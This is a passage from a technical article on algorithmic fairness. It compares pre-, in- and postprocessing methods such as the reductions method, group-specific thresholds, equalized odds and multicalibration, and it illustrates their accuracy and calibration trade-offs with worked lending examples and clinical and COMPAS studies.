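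This makes the lender's decisions about some applicants arbitrary. People in group A with a score of 0.6 get a loan with probability 1/3, and people in group B with a score of 0.4 get one with probability 2/3. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a grid search over penalty weights that returns a single deterministic classifier, but that classifier is either less accurate or modestly violates the constraint. With deterministic cutoffs, the lender could not get the approval gap below 10 points unless it approved everybody or nobody.

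The randomized classifier doesn't provide a usable risk score either. The lender could treat the probability of approval as a score, but in group A it would be 1 for people of whom 80% repay and 1/3 for people of whom 60% repay. Its Brier score would be 0.273, which is worse than giving everyone 0.5. A lender who needs repayment probabilities, for example to set interest rates, has to keep a separate model. The method can't be constrained to preserve calibration or predictive parity, because its constraints cannot be conditioned on the classifier's output.

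Agarwal and colleagues (2018) tested the method with logistic regression and boosted trees on the Adult, COMPAS, law student and Dutch census datasets. It could usually remove most of the disparity with little additional error, although the error rose more on the Dutch census. They measured only classification error and the fairness violation, not calibration or AUC.

*Fair Regression* (2019) extends the reduction to numerical predictions by imposing the constraint at many thresholds at once. FairGBM builds a similar game into gradient boosting, which adds one small decision tree at a time. Error rates change abruptly when a score crosses the cutoff, so FairGBM fits each new tree using a smooth approximation of them, then updates the penalty weights using the actual error rates. It needs only one training run and returns a score for each person, but the constraint doesn't ensure that the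 score is calibrated.

### Penalized risk models in hospital data

Calibration matters in medicine because doctors often choose a treatment based on a patient's estimated risk. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested penalties on three US databases. They used data on 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million from insurance claims and 26,170 from intensive care units in Boston. The outcomes included death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, by sex and by age, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. For each, they trained neural networks with six kinds of penalty and ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10.

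The results for the unpenalized models were largely consistent with Liu and colleagues' theorem. When predicting readmission at Stanford, these models ranked patients much better in some groups than in others, but their average calibration errors were small.

| Group | Readmission rate | AUC | Actual minus predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 5.4% | 0.78 | −0.7 points |
| Black | 5.8% | 0.66 | −0.7 points |
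| Hispanic | 5.4% | 0.77 | −0.2 points |
| Other | 4.4% | 0.80 | −0.6 points |
| White | 4.9% | 0.71 | −0.2 points |

These errors are averages, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. They are also larger than they look, because 0.7 points is about an eighth of the readmission rate for black patients.

With few exceptions, increasing the penalty for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity steadily worsened the AUC and other performance measures in every group. It generally worsened calibration within groups as well. Some penalties for violating demographic parity did similar damage, while others hardly changed performance or calibration. For readmission, one such penalty raised the AUC for black patients from 0.66 to 0.69, but the test set contained only about 45 black patients who were readmitted, so this could easily be chance.

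Penalties sometimes failed to reduce the violation they targeted. In the readmission model, the strongest penalty for unequal opportunity between men and women increased the violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off, and that methods with an explicit constraint, such as that of Agarwal and colleagues, might lose less.

### Net benefit for patients

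A fall in AUC does not necessarily harm patients, because treatment decisions might stay the same. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, therefore also measured the value of the decisions. In its standard form, the net benefit of treating everyone with a score of at least t is

true positives per person − false positives per person × t/(1 − t).

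This generalizes the lender's profit. At a cutoff of 0.75, t/(1 − t) is 3, which is the loss on a default relative to the gain on a repaid loan. The lender has 400 true positives and 100 false positives among 2,000 applicants, so its net benefit is 0.2 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.05, or 100 units in total.

Pfohl and colleagues predicted patients' ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and fatal heart disease, to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. The patients, drawn from an insurance claims database, were aged 40 to 75 and had no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. US guidelines use risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. In the standard formula, one true positive would count as much as about 12 false positives at the lower threshold and 4 at the higher one. Pfohl and colleagues adapted the formula to statins by assuming that treatment reduces everyone's risk by 27.5% and harms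 everyone equally.

Their first experiment compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each subgroup and with four fairness objectives. Two of the objectives penalized differences in AUC or log loss, and the other two were designed to improve the worst subgroup's result. Ordinary training typically gave every subgroup its highest AUC, and the fairness objectives usually did substantially worse. Some alternatives improved calibration in some subgroups, which occasionally led to slightly higher net benefit. But when the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration, no alternative beat ordinary training in any subgroup.

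In the second experiment, they penalized violations of equalized odds. The AUC fell in every subgroup as λ increased, but the effect on calibration depended on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty | Calibration | Net benefit without threshold adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 or 0.056 | Better than without a penalty | Little or no loss |
| λ = 1.78 or 10 | Much worse | Clear loss in every subgroup |

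The mild penalties improved calibration because the ordinary model slightly overestimated everyone's risk. The strongest ones pushed scores towards the overall rate of disease, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Error rates became more equal, but patients would have received worse treatment decisions. The lender's scores similarly moved towards 0.5 when its model didn't know the group.

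Most of the lost net benefit came from miscalibration rather than the decline in AUC, and adjusting the thresholds recovered much of it. Even after adjustment, no penalty did better than ordinary training. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for calibrated models that predict well for every group, then choose thresholds based on the benefits and harms of treatment. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, describes this as advice against in-processing and for postprocessing. That is accurate only if postprocessing includes correcting a threshold for miscalibration, because the adjusted thresholds are meant to treat patients at the same level of actual risk, not to equalize error rates.

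The conclusion also depends on outcomes being recorded equally accurately in every group and on there being enough capacity to treat everyone above the threshold. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each subgroup's net benefit when capacity is limited and raising the lowest. If a hospital can't treat everyone above the best threshold, it could keep the threshold closer to that level for the most underserved groups, though this would somewhat reduce total net benefit. This proposal defines fairness in terms of who benefits from treatment, and a developer can pursue it without adding a penalty during training.

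### When a constraint during training can help

In-processing requires group labels to train the model, but the finished model can make decisions without them. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* that many postprocessing methods need everyone's group at the time of the decision, when a company may be unable or unwilling to collect it. But in-processing takes more engineering work, because a penalty that suits one model may not suit another. It is also harder to explain to lawyers and users than an adjusted cutoff.

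Group labels are sometimes missing from the training data too. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, estimate each person's probability of belonging to each hidden group from features that seem to depend on group membership. They then subtract the part of every feature that these probabilities predict, and fit a linear or logistic regression that limits how strongly its predictions depend on the estimated groups. A variable selection step lets the method work even when there are more features than people. On datasets including Adult and COMPAS, they report substantially smaller disparities with only a modest loss of accuracy.

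The estimated groups may not be the ones anybody wants to protect. For regression problems where several features could reveal the group, Lin and Booth suggest choosing the estimate that leads to the most accurate predictions. This may favour a grouping that has little to do with the outcome, since removing its influence barely reduces accuracy. A developer would need at least some real group labels to check whether the estimated groups are the intended ones.

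A constraint during training can also preserve more accuracy if the model is too simple to use all the available information. Suppose three quarters of people are in group A and the rest are in group B, half of each group has the outcome, and the model can use only one of two features to predict it. The first feature predicts correctly for 80% of group A but is no better than chance for group B. The second predicts correctly for 70% of each group, and is equally accurate for people with and without the outcome. Ordinary training chooses the first feature because its overall accuracy is 72.5%.

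A developer who then wants equalized odds would have to make decisions in group A as uninformative as those in group B, because the model has no information about who in group B will have the outcome. Accuracy would fall to 50%. If the developer instead imposes the constraint during training, the model uses the second feature and is right 70% of the time in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues have doubts about in-processing but give a related reason for studying it, which is that it is well suited to finding the best achievable trade-off with limited data.

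A model that could use both features would avoid the problem, so a developer should first try a better model. Hsu and colleagues (2023) benchmarked almost 400 variations of models and methods on ten datasets, testing whether scores meant the same thing in every group. Some of the methods they tested used group labels only during training and substantially improved the trade-off between performance and fairness. But an ordinary XGBoost model, a form of gradient boosting, often outperformed neural networks with fairness interventions on both performance and fairness.

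## Constraints imposed after training: group-specific thresholds

Using a different cutoff for each group doesn't change the calibration, Brier score or AUC of a lender's credit score within groups, so any loss in performance from the fairness criterion is in the lending decisions.

### The threshold theorem

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, asked which rule for detaining defendants before trial best serves public safety if the rule must also satisfy a fairness criterion. Let Y = 1 if a defendant would commit a violent crime when released, let r(X) be the true risk of this given the defendant's features X, and let d(X) be the probability that the rule detains the defendant. The constant c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. The rule's utility is then

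u(d) = E[Y × d(X)] − c × E[d(X)] = E[d(X) × (r(X) − c)].

The theorem is that the best rule always detains the people whose true risk reaches some threshold. Without a fairness constraint, the threshold is c for everyone. Under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, each group generally has its own.

1. Without a constraint, detaining a person with risk r adds r − c to the utility. The best rule therefore detains everyone with a risk of at least c, whatever their group.
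2. Under demographic parity, the rule must detain the same share q of each group. The choice of q settles how many people are in jail, so all that remains is to prevent as much crime as possible. The best rule does this by detaining the riskiest share q of each group. If risk is distributed differently in the two groups, these shares begin at different levels of risk.
3. Under equal false positive rates, suppose a rule detains 100 people with a 20% risk and releases many people from the same group with a 50% risk. Releasing the 100 frees 80 people who would not have committed a violent crime. The rule can then detain 160 of the riskier people, of whom 80 would not have committed one either. The false positive rate is the same as before, but the rule now prevents 80 violent crimes instead of 20. Any rule that detains lower-risk people and releases higher-risk people in the same group allows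 a swap like this, so only a threshold in each group can be optimal.

The swap also works for equal opportunity if it holds the number of true positives constant instead. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that thresholds remain optimal when false positive rates may differ by a limited amount. They also consider conditional statistical parity, which requires equal detention rates among people who share a legitimate risk factor, such as the number of prior convictions. The best threshold then depends on both the group and that factor.

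The proof assumes that no sizeable set of people has exactly the same risk. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows each person's true risk, which in practice means having a very accurate risk score.

Equal base rates would not remove the conflict. Two groups can have the same average risk while one has more people at the extremes. A single threshold then leads to more detentions in that group, and usually more false positives. Hedden's two rooms of coins also had equal base rates and unequal error rates.

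### The lender with two cutoffs

For a lender who wants to maximize accuracy, c is 0.5 and r is the chance of repayment. The running example has only four scores, so many applicants share a score and the lender sometimes has to choose among them at random.

| Rule | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Accuracy | Approved people who repay, A | Approved people who repay, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
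| One cutoff at 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 70% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Demographic parity | 0.8, and one in three at 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.8, and two in three at 0.4 | 66% | 76% | 56% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8, and one in nine at 0.4 | 66.7% | 80% | 64% |

To approve half of each group, the lender turns away 200 people in group A who have a 60% chance of repaying and accepts 200 in group B who have a 40% chance. Each of these 400 changes reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, for a total of 80 among 2,000 applicants, or 4 percentage points of accuracy. Equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, and under the rule in the table, 53.3% of repayers in each group get a loan.

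Full repair achieved the same parity and accuracy as separate cutoffs, but only by making the scores miscalibrated. With separate cutoffs, a score of 0.6 still means a 60% chance of repayment in every group.

Group-specific thresholds, though, move the conflict between calibration and equal treatment of the groups from the score to the decision. People who receive the same decision now differ more by group in how likely they are to repay. Under demographic parity, the repayment rates of approved people are 20 points apart, compared with 5 points under the single cutoff. Of the people the lender refuses, 44% in group A and 24% in group B would have repaid, compared with 33% and 29% before.

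### Equalized odds and ROC curves

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because two rates have to match at once. The method of Hardt and colleagues starts with each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff. The lender's curves run through these points:

| Lowest score approved | False positive rate, A | True positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | True positive rate, B |
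|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 53.3% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 96.7% | 46.7% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. Apart from approving everybody or nobody, no cutoff in A gives the same pair of rates as any cutoff in B. The lender can get around this by choosing between two cutoffs at random, which puts its expected rates on the straight line between their two points. For example, using a cutoff of 0.4 in group B one time in nine and 0.6 the rest of the time gives a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 53.3%, the same rates that a cutoff of 0.8 gives in group A.

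That is the equal opportunity rule from the previous table, so this lender gets equalized odds with no further loss, because its two groups' curves happen to share a stretch. In general, a group can reach any point on or below its own curve, but equalized odds limits every group to points on or below all of the curves. If the score predicts less well for one group, that group's curve is lower, and decisions about the other group have to get worse to match. A fixed cutoff puts a group on its curve, so getting below the curve requires ignoring the score for some people chosen at random.

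Equal opportunity only requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, so with continuous scores one fixed cutoff per group is enough.

The same method works when the developer has only yes-or-no predictions. With ProPublica's original COMPAS counts, the most accurate rule that equalizes both error rates would clear about 316 of the 2,174 flagged black defendants and flag about 311 of the 1,600 unflagged white defendants, all chosen at random. The false positive rate would be 38% and the true positive rate 62% in both groups, and accuracy would fall from 65% to 62%. Accuracy would probably fall less if the rule used the full ten-point scores, because a yes-or-no flag doesn't distinguish between people on the same side of the cutoff.

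*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, randomized postprocessing of an informative predictor can always satisfy equalized odds and still do better than guessing. The predictor has to be informative about each group, because if one group's ROC curve is the diagonal, equalized odds forces predictions for every other group down to chance.

Hardt and colleagues also show how good the starting score has to be. Take any cutoff, and compare the share of people above it under the actual score with the share above it under the Bayes-optimal score, separately for each group and outcome. Let δ be the largest difference anywhere. For losses between 0 and 1, the best equalized-odds rule derived from the actual score satisfies

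its expected loss ≤ the lowest expected loss of any equalized-odds rule + 2√2 × δ.

If δ is 0.01, postprocessing therefore loses at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy compared with the best rule any method could find. The guarantee is weak when δ is large. In the earlier example of a model that could use only one of two features, postprocessing could reach at most 50% accuracy, while a constraint during training kept 70%.

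### Slack instead of lotteries

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and a little slack often removes the need for lotteries. The standard software for postprocessing handled only exact equality, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a method that allows slack, using a linear program. This is an optimization problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear, and computers solve such problems quickly. It works as follows:

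1. Choose one point for each group, anywhere on or below that group's ROC curve, after filling in any dents in the curve with lotteries.
2. Require the false positive rates of every two groups to differ by no more than the slack, and the same for the true positive rates.
3. Among the choices that remain, pick the one with the lowest total cost of errors, counting each group in proportion to its numbers of people with and without the outcome.

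In an example from Cruz and Hardt, exact equality requires randomization. A slack of 5 percentage points removes that requirement because the groups no longer have to meet at a single point, so each can stay on its own curve.

The lender needs even less. With a cutoff of 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, both error rates differ by only 3.3 points, nobody faces a lottery, and accuracy is 67%. The linear program also gives the lender's entire fairness–accuracy frontier for equalized odds:

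F(ε) = 66.7% + ε/10, until accuracy reaches 70% at a slack of 33.3 points.

Each 10 points of slack therefore adds 1 point of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt used this method to compare postprocessing with constraints imposed before or during training. Their results are in the next section.

### The cost in profit

A small loss of accuracy can mean a large loss of profit. Hardt and colleagues (2016) tested their method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the group variable. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, so lending to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. They counted people as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt on any account, which is much more common than defaulting on a new loan.

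| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Best cutoff for each group, no fairness constraint | 100% |
| One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores were less predictive for minority groups, and the lender couldn't use its better information about white applicants. Equalized odds also made lending more conservative, so people in every group who would repay found it slightly harder to get a loan.

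The ranking of the criteria depends on the lender. For the lender in the running example, who earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, equal opportunity reduces the maximum profit from 100 to 50, and demographic parity reduces it to 40. Under equalized odds, the lender's best option is to make no loans. The best decisions available to both groups have a true positive rate 2.67 times the false positive rate. Most applicants in group B default, so at that ratio only 64% of those approved repay, and the lender needs 75% to break even.

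### Public safety in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) estimated the losses from imposing three fairness criteria, using ProPublica's data on 3,377 black and white defendants. They trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years from everything in the data except race. Its AUC was 0.75, slightly better than COMPAS's 0.73. They then chose thresholds that detained 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS classified as medium or high risk, and averaged the results over 100 random train-test splits.

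With a single threshold, the rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Removing these disparities had the following costs:

| Criterion | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
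| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single threshold would have released the person. Each rule detains 300 out of 1,000 defendants. Under demographic parity, about 51 of those 300 are low risk, and 51 riskier people are released in their place.

These estimates depend on several assumptions. The utility treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally harmful, although jail is much worse for people who lose a job or custody of a child as a result. It counts only immediate effects and uses arrests as a proxy for crimes. The 30% detention rate is also a choice, and a county that could detain fewer people, or offer support to those it released, would face a different trade-off.

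The sample may be skewed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept people who either spent two years at liberty without a violent arrest or had such an arrest within two years. Someone with less than two years of follow-up could enter the sample only through a violent arrest, the same asymmetry Barenstein found two years later in ProPublica's main file. This asymmetry would make violent crime look more common than it was, but its effect on the percentage increases is unclear. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their later experiments because of problems with how the data were collected. The Broward figures are therefore better evidence that the increases can be substantial than of their exact size.

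### Leaving equity to the decision

Even someone who accepts these costs has a reason to impose the criterion on the decisions instead of the predictions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness should not change the choice of predictor. Suppose a college wants students who will do well and also wants to admit more black students. However many places it gives each group, it should fill them with the applicants from that group who are likely to do best, so it needs the most accurate ranking it can get within each group. Its concern for equity should affect only how many people it admits from each group, which it can control with separate thresholds. In their college admissions data, including race as a predictor could increase both equity and efficiency.

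A related economic approach replaces the fairness constraint with an explicit statement of how bad each mistake is. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, study a social planner with preferences of this kind. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, give the resulting threshold:

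threshold = net loss from a false positive / (net loss from a false positive + net loss from a false negative),

where each net loss is the harm of the wrong decision compared with the right one. For the lender who loses 3 on a default and misses out on 1 by refusing a repayer, this gives 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If a planner thought that refusing a creditworthy person in group B was three times as bad as the lost profit, the threshold for that group would be 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5.

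The planner will set different thresholds for two groups only if they think the relative losses from the two kinds of mistake differ between the groups. Caring more about one group in general multiplies both of its losses by the same number, which leaves the fraction, and therefore the threshold, unchanged.

The formula can also show which value judgments would justify a given threshold. Under demographic parity, the lender in the running example has thresholds of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. These would be the best thresholds for someone who thought that lending to a defaulter was 1.5 times as bad as refusing a repayer in group A, but only two thirds as bad in group B. Anyone who finds those judgments hard to defend has a reason to doubt the constraint, at least as a statement of what matters.

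The case for separation is weaker if the model is too simple to use all the available information, as in the example with two features. Separation also requires someone with the authority to set the thresholds. A company that only sells scores can't rely on its customers to adjust their cutoffs, especially if doing so would cost them money.

### Scores for a decision-maker who uses one cutoff

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* offers a solution for that company. Reich and Vijaykumar assume that the decision-maker cares only about its own losses and applies its preferred cutoff to everyone. They design scores that are calibrated within groups, so the decision-maker has no incentive to look at anyone's group, and that produce equal error rates across groups when it applies that cutoff.

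The method first finds the pair of error rates, the same for both groups, that minimizes the decision-maker's loss and is compatible with a calibrated score at its cutoff. It then searches for the calibrated score that produces these error rates while changing the original scores as little as possible. To do this, it pools people with different scores and gives them all their average score.

In the lender example, the lender would approve people in group A with a score of 0.6 at a cutoff of 0.5, but must refuse them under the equalized-odds rule above. The designer therefore has to pool them with applicants who have scores of 0.4 and 0.2. Pooling all 600 gives each a score of 0.467, which is just below the cutoff and still calibrated because 46.7% of them repay. In group B, the 333 people to be approved could all get a score of 0.64 and everyone else 0.28. The lender then applies its usual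 cutoff and gets equal error rates. The average Brier score rises from 0.200 to 0.212, but a design that pools fewer people can get it down to about 0.204.

This is only possible if the cutoff isn't too extreme. At the profitable cutoff of 0.75, approved people in both groups would have to repay at least 75% of the time, but with equal error rates, the repayment rate among approved people in group B can't exceed 64%. The only solution is to give everyone a score below the cutoff. More informative features would raise both ROC curves and make more cutoffs feasible.

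Reich and Vijaykumar tested the method in 2020 on the COMPAS scores, with a cutoff of 0.54, and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also used a US household survey with more than 1,800 features to predict who could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. They imagined a lender who considers a default ten times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, and so lends only above a score of about 0.9. Here they aimed for equal opportunity between people with and without education beyond secondary school.

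| Rule | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated | Mean squared error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 0.517 | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.072 |
| Equal opportunity, separate cutoffs | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% | Not reported |
| Equal opportunity, calibrated score, one cutoff | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.073 |

Equal opportunity raised the lender's loss by 3%. Also requiring a calibrated score did not raise the loss further and hardly affected the score's accuracy. But the gap in false positive rates reversed. Before, 34.1% of the more educated people who would not repay had got a loan, compared with 25.5% of the less educated. Afterwards, the rates were 29.9% for the more educated and 33.9% for the less educated.

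### Multicalibration

Group-specific thresholds work as intended only if the scores are right for each group that gets its own threshold. A score can be calibrated for men, women, black people and white people and still be badly wrong for black women. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, asks for approximate calibration in every one of a large collection of overlapping subgroups:

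P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, X in C) ≈ s, for every score s and every subgroup C in the collection.

The basic algorithm looks for people in a subgroup who share a score that differs noticeably from their actual outcome rate. It changes their scores to that rate and repeats the search until it finds no more such errors. If a share m of the population had scores that were off by δ, correcting them reduces the Brier score by m × δ².

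Suppose the lender starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.250. Group A makes up half of the applicants and repays 60% of the time, so correcting its scores lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.005. Correcting group B's scores lowers it by the same amount, to 0.240. If the collection also includes income bands within each group, the algorithm can go on to correct those. Every correction lowers the Brier score, which can't go below zero, so the process must end. Given enough data, multicalibration therefore improves accuracy, whereas the fairness criteria on decisions usually reduce it.

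It also makes some misleading scores easier to detect. The scores from the bank that looked only at applicants' neighbourhoods would fail if the collection included high earners in poor neighbourhoods.

Multicalibration doesn't equalize error rates, so a developer who wants equal rates still has to set thresholds afterwards, but it makes them easier to set. When scores are calibrated, the expected number of repayers in any set of people is the sum of their scores. In group B, for example, the scores add up to 400, and the scores of 0.6 or above add up to 200. A cutoff of 0.6 therefore has a true positive rate of 50%, which the lender can calculate without waiting to see who repays. The lender could do the same for any subgroup in the collection, including one that nobody thought of protecting when the model was trained. However, the developer needs more data to tell a real error from chance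 in a smaller subgroup.

### Treating equal risks differently

The most common objection to group-specific thresholds, which Corbett-Davies and Goel raised over COMPAS, is that they treat people with the same risk differently. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a rule that detains black defendants with a risk of at least 20% and white defendants with a risk of at least 10%. A white defendant with a risk of 15% would go to jail, while a black defendant with the same risk would go home. The lender's rule for demographic parity even gives some applicants in group B a better chance of a loan than applicants in group A who are more likely to repay. The law also restricts such differences in treatment in some settings, as a later section explains.

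Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) describe a choice between two kinds of disparity: treatment disparity, which means formally treating members of different groups differently, and impact disparity, which means that the groups' outcomes differ. Group-specific thresholds can remove impact disparity by deliberately introducing treatment disparity. A model constrained during training doesn't use group membership once it is finished, but Lipton and colleagues argue that it still treats groups differently, indirectly, when other features correlate with the group. On this view, the other methods also treat groups differently, and separate thresholds mainly make that visible.

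Hardt and colleagues defend the different treatment by asking who should bear the burden of the lender's uncertainty. Under a single cutoff, it falls on creditworthy people in the group that the score identifies less well. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears more of it, and so has a reason to collect better data about that group. This is a good argument when the lender can improve its predictions, but it is less persuasive when the uncertainty is irreducible, as with Hedden's coins.

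Hardt and colleagues also acknowledge a serious limit to their criterion. They construct two scenarios in which the groups, outcomes and scores have the same statistics. In the first, the best score uses the applicant's group, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, and correcting the score removes what looks like profiling. In the second, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between groups, and the correction amounts to affirmative action. No test based only on groups, outcomes and scores can tell the scenarios apart, so the method would adjust the decisions in the same way in both. Whether the adjustment is justified depends on facts that the method doesn't use.

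### When others see only the decision

A calibrated score is of little use to people who never see it. Suppose the lender satisfies demographic parity and sells its loans to an investor who knows only each borrower's group. With the same gains and losses as before, the average loan earns 0.04 in group A and loses 0.76 in group B. Under the single cutoff, it lost 0.14 in group A and 0.33 in group B. The investor now has a much stronger reason to pay less for loans to group B, or to refuse them, so the disparity that the lender removed could return when the loans are sold.

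The lender could pass on the scores along with the decisions. The investor would then know that a borrower in group B with a score of 0.8 is as good a risk as one in group A with the same score. But the investor could also undo the adjustment by applying its own single cutoff to the scores. Reich and Vijaykumar's pooled scores prevent this as long as the investor's cutoff is close to the one they were designed for. In the lender's simplest version, any cutoff above 0.467 and up to 0.64 leads to the same equal-error decisions. Extending the method to protect a wider range of cutoffs leaves fewer error rates to choose from and makes the scores less accurate.

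## Which stage loses least accuracy: head-to-head experiments

Group-specific thresholds do not change a score's calibration. If they also reduce accuracy no more than other methods do, a developer has little reason to alter the data or the training procedure. Researchers have compared the three stages on the same datasets several times, and their conclusions conflict.

### A survey that ranked postprocessing last

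Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, tested 18 variants of 13 fairness methods on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. On all three, postprocessing was on average 2–5% less accurate than preprocessing and in-processing methods that targeted the same criterion. They found no significant difference between preprocessing and in-processing. They attribute postprocessing's lower accuracy to the fact that it comes late and doesn't use people's features, which leaves it less room to balance accuracy and fairness.

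This explanation fits the methods they tested better than it fits thresholds on a score. Their version of Hardt and colleagues' method used only the model's yes-or-no predictions. Suppose the hypothetical lender keeps only its decisions from the single cutoff of 0.5, not its scores. The most accurate way to equalize both error rates is then to refuse a random quarter of the 700 approved applicants in group A and approve a random quarter of the 700 refused applicants in group B. Accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%. With the scores, the lender could equalize both error rates at 66.7% accuracy. That 4.2-point difference is about the size of the gap in the survey, but the example doesn't establish how much of the survey's gap has the same cause.

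The other two postprocessing methods also used randomness. The method of Pleiss and colleagues withholds information about randomly chosen people to keep the scores calibrated, a requirement the competing methods didn't have to meet. The other method randomly changes decisions close to the cutoff until approval rates match.

The datasets were also weak. The COMPAS file had 7,214 people, the same number as the ProPublica file with the follow-up mistake. German Credit has only 1,000 people, and 300 were in the test set, so one percentage point of accuracy is three people. Islam and colleagues compared men and women in that dataset, but its coding does not reliably identify a person's sex.

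Postprocessing did better on other measures. It was generally fast, and errors in the training data affected it less. Its results hardly depended on the type of model, whereas preprocessing results varied noticeably with the model that Islam and colleagues trained on the altered data.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt designed the experiment in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* to remove two flaws that they saw in earlier comparisons.

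One flaw in these comparisons is that developers usually make postprocessing satisfy the fairness constraint exactly, while most other methods leave some violation. For example, the lender's thresholds are 66.7% accurate when they satisfy equalized odds exactly. The reweighed model that knows each applicant's group reaches 67%, but its error rates differ by up to 3.3 points between groups. The thresholds also reach 67% if the lender allows them the same gap.

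The other flaw is unequal base models. A fairness method that uses gradient boosting may beat thresholds on a logistic regression simply because gradient boosting predicts better. A fair comparison requires knowing how accurate the constrained model could have been without its constraint. Unprocessing estimates this as follows:

1. Take a model trained with a fairness method and keep its scores.
2. Ignore the constraint and choose the cutoff in each group that gives the highest accuracy.
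3. Compare the resulting accuracy with that of other models, all without a constraint.
4. To compare two models under a constraint, choose new cutoffs for both with the same slack.

In the reweighed model, group A applicants with a 60% chance of repaying have a score of 0.5, so the lender refuses them. Unprocessing lowers the cutoff for group A to, say, 0.4 and keeps group B's at 0.5. This reverses the effect of reweighing, so the lender makes the same decisions as with the original model and accuracy returns to 70%.

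Unprocessing has little effect on ordinary models because they are usually close to calibrated within groups, and the most accurate cutoff for a calibrated score is the same in every group.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a US census survey: income, employment, health insurance, commuting time and whether people had moved house. Each task had 0.6 to 2.3 million records. A sixth task used 49,075 records from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey to predict who would use medical services at least ten times in a year. They grouped people by race, with four groups in the census data and three in the medical data. They also repeated the census tasks with only black and white people, for a total of 11 settings.

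They combined four types of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods, wherever the software allowed it.

| Stage of the constraint | Method | Types of model | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | All four | 4 |
| Before training | Learned fair representations | All four | 4 |
| Before training | Correlation remover | All four | 4 |
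| During training | Reductions method, randomized | All four | 4 |
| During training | Reductions method, grid search | All except neural networks | 3 |
| During training | FairGBM | Gradient boosting | 1 |

For each of the 20 pairings, they trained 50 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. This produced 1,000 models in each of the 11 settings, or 11,000 in total.

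They unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, regardless of its fairness. For that model, they found the best group-specific cutoffs at each level of slack, in steps of one percentage point. They then compared the results with those of all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

In all 11 settings, the single model with adjusted cutoffs matched or beat every other model at every level of slack, within 95% confidence intervals. The comparison favored the competing methods, because each pairing had 50 chances to produce a good result on the test data, while Cruz and Hardt had chosen the single model in advance.

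Among the other methods, FairGBM and the randomized reductions method had the best trade-offs. Learned representations could make error rates nearly equal, but they lost much accuracy. Thresholding was also fast, usually taking a few seconds to find the cutoffs once the scores were available. Both versions of the reductions method took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

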